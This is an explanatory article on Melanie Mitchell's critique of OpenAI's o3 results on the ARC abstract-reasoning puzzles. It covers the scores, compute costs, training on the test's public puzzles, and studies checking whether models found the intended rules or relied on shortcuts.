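# Melanie Mitchell on OpenAI's o3, the ARC tests and reasoning models

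## What did o3 score on ARC, and why did Mitchell take the test seriously?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test intelligence in both people and machines. AI systems did badly on it for five years. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with much more computation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded in her newsletter with *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, dated 23 December 2024. She called o3's performance "quite amazing" and then asked what it was evidence of.

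Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Her *Curriculum Vita* lists a 1990 doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a computer model of analogy-making, and she has worked on abstraction and analogy in machines ever since. She and two colleagues made ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles in 16 groups, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside" (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). She also writes a newsletter that Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls "widely read".

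### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle, or "task", shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule transforms the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* (2023) explains a puzzle in which small shapes are scattered across a grid and each must be given a colour. A solver first has to see that touching cells belong together as one object. It then has to work out that an object's colour depends on its kind of shape. L-shapes turn blue, U-shapes turn pink, and shapes like a lower-case h turn red, whatever their size, position or rotation. The solver then gets a test grid with a new arrangement of shapes and has two attempts to produce the whole coloured grid with every cell correct.

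People see the grids as pictures. AI systems usually get them as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which Mitchell co-wrote.

The puzzles require no vocabulary or facts about the world. Chollet based them on what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, ideas that humans have from birth or pick up very early. He used three kinds: dividing the world into objects, counting and comparing small quantities, and basic geometry, such as symmetry and containment. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as, roughly, how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. On that definition, a high score means little unless one knows how much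 the solver had practised. So every ARC task follows a different rule, and the only prior knowledge that should help is knowledge everyone has.

Chollet published 800 of the tasks and held back 200. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe how the sets divide:

- The 400 training tasks are easy, and show newcomers the format and the concepts involved.
- The 400 public evaluation tasks are harder. Researchers use them to check their own programs.
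- The 100 semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models over the internet.
- The 100 private tasks decide competitions.

The semi-private set exists because a model like OpenAI's runs only on its maker's computers. Anyone testing it has to send the puzzles to the company, and the organisers did not want the private set to end up in somebody's training data. They accept some risk of leakage with the semi-private one.

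### What a reasoning model does

o3 is a reasoning model, a language model whose developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its chain of thought. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to 2022, when researchers found that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt asked them to "think step by step". With o1, in 2024, OpenAI began training models to do this unprompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and also with more time spent "thinking" about each question.

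That extra work on each question is called inference-time compute, and Mitchell explains it in her post by comparing four kinds of system. A neural network that reads handwriting needs a lot of computation to learn from labelled examples, but very little to classify a new letter. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training. It scored positions with a human-written formula and searched a huge number of possible continuations at every move. AlphaGo, the Go program, needed a lot of computation for both training and play. Its networks trained on games against themselves, then guided a search through the most likely moves during play. Mitchell groups o1 and o3 with AlphaGo because they start from a language model that took a lot of computation to train, then use a fair amount more on each question.

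Chollet and colleagues point out that a method that searches for its answers can always score higher if someone pays for more searching, so a score reflects both the method and its budget.

### The December 2024 scores

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competition, tested o3 in two settings that OpenAI chose, and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 6 samples, or independent attempts, per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5%. As Mitchell understood the procedure, the model's answer was the one that appeared most often among the samples. The set has 100 tasks, but scores can be fractional because some tasks have more than one test grid. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, so the tested version is now called o3-preview. The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 to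 distinguish them from later sets.

The jump in score was unprecedented on ARC. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, scored 5% on the same set, and an early version of o1 scored 18%. On the private set, the best entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5%, after four years in which the top score had risen only from 20% to 33%. The jump looks a little less sudden given that, according to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of the low-compute competition programs could by then score 81% on the private set, though no single program came near that.

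o3-preview could not enter the main competition, which offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on the private set. Entries had to run within 12 hours on the competition's own machines, with no internet access, and winners had to publish their code. o3 was reachable only over the internet, through OpenAI. Its scores therefore went on a separate leaderboard for commercial models.

How the scores compare with human ability depends on which people are tested, and on which puzzles. Mitchell's post gives a human score of about 85%, an earlier estimate based on part of the training set. In *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Mitchell traces this figure to a New York University study of online workers and warns that it is probably too high for the harder sets. That study, *Fast and flexible* by Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), covered only 40 tasks.

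A larger study by some of the same researchers confirmed the warning. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on all 800 published tasks, with three attempts at each. The average was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set. They quote 83.8% for the earlier study, roughly 20 points above the evaluation average. About 8 of those points come from the original 40 tasks being easier than the training set as a whole, and 12 from the evaluation tasks being harder still. The 64% is somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the participants on the evaluation tasks did not finish. Depending on how the missing answers are filled in, the true average could be anywhere from 56% to 69%.

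| Solver | Task set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Semi-private | 5% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Best 2024 competition entry | Private | 55.5% | Chollet and colleagues |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Semi-private | 75.7% | ARC Prize |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Semi-private | 87.5% | ARC Prize |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Public evaluation | 82.8% | ARC Prize |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Public evaluation | 91.5% | ARC Prize |
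| People, average after two attempts | Public evaluation | 60.2% | LeGris and colleagues |
| People, average after three attempts | Public evaluation | 64.2% | LeGris and colleagues |

o3-preview's 87.5% and the human average of 64% come from different sets of puzzles, so they can't be compared directly. On the public evaluation set, which both attempted, o3-preview scored well above the average person at either budget, though those puzzles had been online for years and some may have been in its training data. It was not clearly ahead of capable people. Two testers who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. LeGris and colleagues found that all but 10 of the 800 published tasks were solved by at least one person who tried them, though each person tried only a few.

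### Chollet's reading

Chollet, who had spent years arguing that language models could not do this, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in ARC Prize's report. He pointed out that developers had made language models vastly bigger between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, yet the ARC score had risen only from 0% to 5%. He concluded that making them bigger still would not have produced 75%, so o3 had to be doing something new.

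Chollet also had a theory of what that was. He described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one and runs it, which works well unless no stored program fits the task. He suggested that o3 could combine the pieces into a new program by searching through possible chains of thought for one that described how to solve the puzzle. He compared this to the way AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero searches through moves, but said he was speculating. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the comparison was misguided because o1 and o3 might simply be one language model producing text from start to finish, with no search procedure around it. Mitchell wrote that she was not sure who was right. If Lambert is right, o3's scores don't change, but Chollet's explanation of them loses its main part.

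Chollet did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and even at the larger budget it left about 9% of the public evaluation set unsolved. He expected o3 to do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor then in preparation.

### Why Mitchell valued the test

Mitchell was interested in ARC long before o3. In her 2023 post on the corpus, she called forming concepts and abstractions AI's most important open problem. Her example was that people learn "on top of" from physical cases, such as a cat on top of a television, and then easily understand being "on top of" one's work or "at the top of" a hierarchy. ARC appealed to her as a small, open-ended domain for studying that ability, with the knowledge a solver needs beforehand made explicit. She thought a program that could solve such puzzles in general would be a significant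 step toward humanlike abstraction, but she doubted that larger language models would achieve this, even ones that could handle images. Judged by scores alone, o3-preview is evidence against that doubt.

But Mitchell had never valued the score on its own. Her post on o3 sets out three assumptions, drawn from Chollet's paper, that she thought made ARC worth solving. A solver should need little or no training on ARC-like puzzles, since core knowledge ought to be enough. It should need only one to four demonstrations of each rule. And it should not use much computation. Chollet had put this last condition more tentatively, as something one might want from an intelligent system, and Mitchell added that it seemed important to her.

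She gave her reason in the earlier post on the competition, where she discussed a program that had GPT-4o write about 5,000 candidate solutions to each puzzle and then revise the most promising. This reminded her of chess, where computers play well largely by looking ahead through enormous numbers of moves, while strong human players look at far fewer because they recognise what kind of position they are in. A player that is better at abstraction needs to search less, so heavy search is a hint, but not proof, that a solver is solving puzzles without the ability ARC was meant to measure.

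The leading entries of 2024 had already broken all three assumptions by training on large numbers of extra puzzles, retraining on variations of each test puzzle, and generating many candidate answers. Mitchell was surprised that these methods worked so well and "a bit disappointed", so she was holding OpenAI to the same standards as the other entries. o3-preview looked better than those entries in one respect because, as far as she could tell, it used only the original demonstrations. But it plainly broke the assumption about computation and at least partly broke the one about training.

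Mitchell asked how much of o3's score came from computing power, since the higher result took over 1,000 samples per puzzle. OpenAI had also tuned the model on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and she asked whether it could do as well without them. Her most pressing question was whether o3 solved the puzzles by abstraction at all, which a correct answer does not settle. Moskvichev and colleagues had similarly argued in 2023 that a program may solve one ARC counting puzzle without any general grasp of counting.

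Mitchell gave the example of a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network got very high scores, but it played dramatically worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which moves to make for which patterns of pixels, without learning concepts of a paddle or a ball that would still apply after a small change to the screen. To find out whether o3 was like this, she proposed testing it on variants of puzzles it had solved and on problems outside ARC that use the same concepts. She also proposed checking whether it could explain its answers using those concepts.

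## Did the score depend on heavy computing and on training for the test?

### How extra samples raise a score

Mitchell writes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that o3-preview's answer to each puzzle came from a vote among its independent attempts. Voting works because correct attempts all produce the same grid, while wrong ones tend to differ. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle in 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are nearly all different. In six attempts, there is about a 42% chance that the right grid will appear at most once, in which case it may tie or lose. In 1,024 attempts, it will appear about 300 times and win easily.

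Voting does not help if the model's most common answer is wrong, since extra samples then make that answer more likely to win. The larger number of samples mostly made o3-preview more reliable on puzzles it could already solve some of the time. About 170 times as many samples raised the semi-private score only modestly, from 75.7% to 87.5%.

ARC Prize also published how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produced. The six-sample run on the 100 semi-private puzzles took 33.5 million tokens, and the 1,024-sample run took 5.7 billion. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, roughly the length of a short novel, so the larger run made more attempts of about the same length. Even the six-sample run used a lot of computing, producing the equivalent of six short novels per puzzle.

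### Brute force or search?

Mitchell's first comment, on the social network Bluesky, was that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", referring to the 1,024 samples. In her newsletter she admitted that "brute-force" wasn't a good term, because the language model produces each chain of thought in an "intelligent" way. She replaced it with "heuristic search", which she also uses to describe what Deep Blue did in chess. In o3's case, a trained network would act as a good but imperfect guide to which possibilities are worth trying.

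Chollet also rejected the idea of brute force, though he was not addressing Mitchell. In ARC Prize's report of 20 December, he wrote that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute to the benchmark", and that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same results. Simple arithmetic supports him, since there are 10^100 ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours, and 1,024 blind guesses would achieve nothing. But he also mentioned that basic brute enumeration had scored up to 50% on ARC years earlier, so the puzzles were never very hard to solve by plain search. Mitchell's objection still applies despite her change of wording, because she wanted a solver that needs little search of any kind, and o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle at the higher setting.

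Within each sample, o3 may have been searching through chains of thought, as Chollet supposed, or just writing one long answer, as Nathan Lambert thought possible. Chollet thought one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths and back out of many of them. But that total is the sum of 1,024 separate answers of 56,000 tokens each, and a language model can write an answer of that length without a search procedure. The token count is therefore not a reason to believe in a hidden search, though it doesn't rule one out.

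Some evidence supports Chollet. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that typical systems writing a single chain of thought levelled off at about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, well below even the version of o3 that OpenAI later released. ARC Prize suggested that o3 might use some improved way of sampling, but this was speculation because ARC Prize lacked details of o3's design.

If Chollet is right about how o3 works, its method has a weakness that he also pointed out. A solver that writes computer code can test the code on a puzzle's examples. A chain of thought is in ordinary language, so another model has to evaluate it, and that model may do so badly when a puzzle is unlike anything in its training.

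### What the computation cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. Every published cost is therefore a token count multiplied by the price of some other model, and the estimates have moved a lot:

- In December 2024, the estimates were about $20 per puzzle for the six-sample run and about $3,000 for the 1,024-sample run.
- In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. A TechCrunch story carried by BusinessGhana put the new estimate for the larger run at possibly $30,000 per puzzle. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match but "still a proxy".
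- In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. At that rate, 5.7 billion tokens cost $456,000, or $4,560 for each of the 100 puzzles. The six-sample run comes to $2,680, or about $26 each.

The number of tokens was the same throughout. The estimates are also retail prices, so they don't show what OpenAI spent to run the model.

Mitchell wrote that the high-compute evaluation had cost over $1 million, "a lot of money to solve 100 little puzzles". That figure seems to be for the 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize originally put the cost of the six-sample run on those puzzles at $6,677 and said the larger run took roughly 172 times as much computation, which works out to about $1.15 million. The current estimate for the 100 semi-private puzzles is less than half her figure.

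Her underlying complaint holds at any of these prices. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger run cost around 900 times that per puzzle, and the smaller one about five times. Only the smaller run met the $10,000 spending limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

Chollet expected the cost to fall dramatically within months or years, and it did. According to a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's lower score for about 49 cents per puzzle. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed o3-preview's higher score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI said this cost roughly 390 times less than o3-preview, which works out at about $12 per puzzle.

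| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |

Scores kept rising in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 between June and November. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by 2026 standards, scored 87.5% in August, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 samples. The list doesn't include costs, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run. Mitchell had proposed something similar in her post, either stricter limits on running time and cost or separate categories for different amounts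 of computation.

The length of a model's reasoning is better evidence of how much it searches than its price, which companies can also lower by charging less per token. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) described an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with only 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. So at least some of these puzzles don't need a long search. By Mitchell's reasoning about chess, a short search suggests that the solver understands the position well. It could equally come from training on many similar puzzles.

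### Training on ARC's own puzzles

OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 of the public training puzzles but gave ARC Prize no details of how it did so. Training on them was allowed, since they exist for practice and none of the semi-private puzzles share their rules. Mitchell asked whether o3 could do as well without this training, because she was applying a stricter standard, that a solver should need little or no practice.

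By that standard, o3-preview still looked better than the 2024 competition entries, which used extra puzzles and altered examples and had disappointed Mitchell. She suggested calling those entries' results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that large amounts of data and computation work better than building knowledge into a system.

A later program, CompressARC, keeps close to her assumptions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tiny neural network by Isaac Liao and a colleague. It starts with random settings, with no earlier training on ARC or anything else, and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. This takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, which is impressive for its size but far below o3-preview's 82.8% on the public evaluation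 puzzles.

The release of o3 in April 2025 seemed to answer Mitchell's question more directly, because OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC. Released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, against 75.7% for o3-preview with six samples. At medium it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so the true figure could be as high as 60%. At the high setting it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it finished tended to be the easier ones, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

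It is unclear whether the missing training caused the drop of more than 20 points, because other changes to the model could also have lowered the score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that released o3 was a different model with less computation available for each question. It could also handle images, which o3-preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller and had a different architecture. Released o3 was also not entirely new to ARC, since the public puzzles had been online for years and ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely.

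A proper test would train one model with and without the 300 puzzles and give both versions the same number of samples. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet tested a version without ARC training, and the note was still in its report when it revised the prices a year later.

The released model's scores limit how much the ARC training can explain. GPT-4o's training data presumably included ARC puzzles from the web too, and it scored 5%. Released o3 scored 53% with no deliberate ARC training, so most of the gain from 5% to 53% must have come from something else, such as learning to reason at length. ARC training may explain much of the remaining gain, from 53% to 75.7%, or very little of it.

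### Overfitting to the format

The worry about training for the test also applies to later models, which can learn a great deal about ARC from public data even if no company deliberately trains them on it. In December 2025, ARC Prize said it believed that models were overfitting to both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, meaning that they learned the particulars of the training data at the expense of general patterns. It did not know whether developers had intended this. Keeping the test puzzles private used to guard against overfitting. But if the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on enough public material has an advantage on both, even if no private puzzle has leaked.

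ARC Prize's evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. That mapping cannot be inferred from the grids alone. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but also maintained that reasoning models can adapt to some tasks outside their knowledge. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they could not say precisely how much the overfitting raised scores.

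Beger and colleagues, Mitchell's group, ran a small experiment that comes closer to measuring whether models depend on the colour code, rather than just know it. They had noticed that models sometimes used the colour numbers as quantities, and wondered whether models had become too accustomed to seeing the puzzles written that way. So they replaced each digit from 0 to 9 with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles and their rules the same. They then gave both versions of the public evaluation sets to GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, with the prompt that ARC Prize had used for o3, and ran everything twice.

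| Puzzle set and run | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the two runs with the same encoding differ by less than 4 points, so a drop of about 14 points is unlikely to be chance. A solver that had grasped each rule in terms of shapes and colours should do about as well whichever characters stand for the colours. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks, and suggest that GPT-5.2 may have been using numerical shortcuts.

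They call the experiment preliminary, and the result has other possible explanations. Training data contains many grids of digits, such as tables and matrices, but few grids of punctuation marks. A language model may also split a row of symbols into tokens less regularly than a row of digits, which would make it harder to keep track of positions in the grid. Either problem could lower the score of a model that had never trained on ARC. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 no longer means green, could help separate these explanations. The grids would look just as familiar, but what the model had learned about ARC's colour code would no longer help.

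GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits, solving 63% to 67% of the public evaluation puzzles in a single attempt. People averaged about 64% on the same set in the study by LeGris and colleagues, but they had three attempts and saw the puzzles as coloured pictures. Familiarity with the digits may therefore account for much of GPT-5.2's lead over the average person, but not for most of its score. This result may not hold for o3-preview, an earlier model that OpenAI had deliberately trained on ARC puzzles and that Mitchell's group did not test.

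## Did o3 solve the puzzles with the abstractions people use?

Mitchell's doubt began with the Breakout network, whose scores collapsed when researchers moved the paddle. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that experiment. The researchers trained their own network on the ordinary game with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, then tested it on the altered game without further training. It averaged 0.6 points per game. Their other program, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41. That program received a list of the objects on the screen, but A3C averaged only 11 points with the same information.

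Kansky and colleagues did not report how A3C scored on ordinary Breakout. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that a network trained with the same algorithm scored over 400 points on the ordinary game and at most 3 on altered versions.

Cognitive scientists would say that this network had high performance but low competence. Performance is the score on a test, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. Competence can also be high when performance is low, as when a child who can add fails a sum because the print is too small. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes the psychologist Michael Frank, who suggests studying language models with the methods developmental psychologists use on children.

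Mitchell proposed tests for o3 in December 2024. Her group mainly pursued the last of these, checking whether a model could explain its answers using the right concepts. They used ConceptARC, which also comes close to another of her proposals because it presents each concept in many different puzzles. But the puzzles all use grids, so the study did not test whether o3 could use the same concepts outside ARC.

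### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues first posted their study in October 2025. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of its 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three test grids. The researchers counted each test grid as a separate task, for a total of 480. They tested the released version of o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but not o3-preview, so their results are only indirect evidence about the December 2024 scores.

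The models received the grids either as numbers or as images, with or without the ability to write and run Python code. They had one attempt at each puzzle and had to state the rule in words along with the output grid. The human answers came from the original ConceptARC study, whose participants saw the puzzles as images. That study collected rules only for puzzles that people solved.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three main classes:

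- An intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind.
- An unintended rule fits the examples by way of some other pattern.
- An incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed it. As a check, four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

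In one puzzle, each grid contains several coloured shapes, and the solver must remove the top and bottom ones. One person's rule was "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude, given the grids as numbers, stated essentially the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples by coincidence, so the researchers classed it as unintended, but it produced the wrong grid. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which does not fit the examples.

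o3 did better on a puzzle about picking out the colour in the middle. Its rule, when it had Python, was to return the middle element. Claude and Gemini instead looked for the numbers that appeared least often and took the second smallest. They got the right answer anyway.

Unintended rules can be hard to catch from answers alone. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for the examples and all three test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle if the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than another shape did.

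### Results with text

At medium reasoning effort and without Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks when given them as text, while people solved 73%. Gemini solved 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, though Claude's figure rises to 72.5% if correct answers in the wrong format are counted. The researchers compared the three models' rules using the runs with Python, where scores were slightly lower.

| Solver | Tasks solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
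|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct answers. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, but its accuracy still overstates how often it found the intended abstraction.

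The human figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers could not classify nearly 19% of people's rules. Some participants gave no usable rule, and others were too vague. Excluding those rules raises the share of unintended and incorrect ones to about 9%. If all of them reflected a shortcut or a mistake, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points.

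The percentages also imply that o3 produced the right grid on 96% of the roughly 275 tasks where it stated an intended rule, but on 55% of the roughly 137 where it stated an unintended one. This fits Mitchell's view that shortcuts generalise less well, although harder puzzles may have led to both more shortcuts and more errors. o3 therefore already lost points on nearly half of the tasks where it stated an unintended rule.

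People were also much more likely to use words like "object" and "shape" in their rules, while the models were more likely to use words like "cell", "row" and "value". Some of this difference is expected, because people saw pictures and the models read numbers.

### Results with images

When o3 received the puzzles as images, its accuracy at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. With Python it reached 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grids. But 40.0% of its rules in that setting were the intended ones, so its accuracy understates how often it found the right idea. The gap was even wider for Gemini, which solved 5.8% of the tasks but stated the intended rule on 23.5%.

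Many of the errors were visual. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly out of position or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in about half of o3's classifiable answers to image puzzles.

### Was the obstacle reasoning or reading the grid?

A similar problem may affect puzzles given as text, as the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar argued days after the o3-preview result in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024). Earlier models did well on small puzzles but struggled once the example grids had more than about 512 cells in total, while o3-preview could handle perhaps 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000, so a model's score jumps once it can handle that size. People's success rates did not depend on grid size, which suggests that the larger puzzles are not harder to reason about.

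Large grids are awkward for a language model because it reads them as text, one row at a time. Two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart, so the model has to match digits from distant parts of the text to recognise an object. Bober-Irizar tested this by doubling every row and column in 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved. The rules and pictures were essentially the same apart from the pictures' size, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's improvement.

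This experiment is also close to the first test Mitchell proposed, a variant of a puzzle the model had already solved. Its result resembles the Breakout result. The experiment checks only the final grid, so it cannot show whether o1-mini stopped applying the concept or just lost track of the cells.

In the text runs with Python, o3 stated the intended rule with only 9% of its wrong answers, so mistakes in drawing the answer can explain only a small part of its errors. Misreading the examples could still have led it to the wrong rule, however. Grid size probably did hold o3 back. It solved only 47% of the "clean up" tasks, which require reproducing most of a large grid, while people solved 89%. On counting tasks, where the answers are often small, o3 beat people by 80% to 61%.

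For images, the evidence that perception is the bottleneck is stronger. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each image in words before it tried to find the rule. It described the images one at a time, so the descriptions could not contain patterns found across images. Models did significantly better with this step than with the images alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception.

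Wang and colleagues used three other sets of visual puzzles rather than ARC-AGI-1 itself. They also prompted the model to look for things people naturally notice, such as objects and shapes. Dividing a scene into objects is part of the core knowledge that Chollet built ARC around, so some of what they count as perception is part of what ARC is supposed to test.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that ARC measures visual and spatial analogy more than general reasoning. It adds that the test may be unfair to language models because it leaves out language to be fair to people.

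The perception account is compatible with the findings of Mitchell's group. A model that has trouble detecting shapes in rows of digits may count cells or compare colour numbers instead. That would explain its unintended rules, but they would still be less general than the intended ones.

### How far the stated rules can be trusted

The study depends on the models' stated rules reflecting how they solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid the model gave with it, correct or not, and found that it did in over 90% of cases. For o3 working from text, the figure was 98%.

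This shows that the explanations were related to the answers, but it does not prove that the rules produced the answers. The models gave the rule and the grid together after they had finished reasoning, so a model could have found the grid another way and then written a rule to match. The same doubt applies to chains of thought.

The comparison with people has another weakness, because people saw coloured pictures while the models in the text runs were given numbers. The researchers accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers, and nobody has tested this on ConceptARC. They reply that others had claimed humanlike abstraction on the basis of scores from these same number grids, so it is fair to check how the models got them. That is a good answer to those claims, but it leaves open whether o3 was worse at abstraction than a person would be under the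 same conditions.

Stephen Downes, commenting on the research, objected that solving the puzzles requires working out what their author intended. A few examples always fit many rules, and Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules are not wrong. ARC relies on a shared preference for simple rules about objects, numbers and space. "Remove the top and bottom objects" is simpler than Gemini's rule to anyone who sees objects, but a rule about digits may be just as simple for a system that reads rows of digits. Downes's objection is a reason not to call such rules failures of reasoning, but it doesn't undermine Mitchell's narrower claim that they are not the abstractions people use.

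The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times. The overall percentages stayed about the same, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the tasks. So o3 might not have made the same mistake on the top-and-bottom puzzle in another run. The researchers did not run ConceptARC at high reasoning effort or on any model newer than these three.

### Newer models and harder checks

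Mitchell's group tested newer models in a different way in September 2026. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can do more with it than solve one test grid. They gave five models the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and tested five other uses of each rule:

- writing a program that carries it out
- judging whether new pairs of grids follow it
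- making up a new example
- repairing a faulty example
- working backwards from an output grid to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles under the usual scoring. The five models passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their usual scores. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest usual score, 63%, but passed all five checks about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88%.

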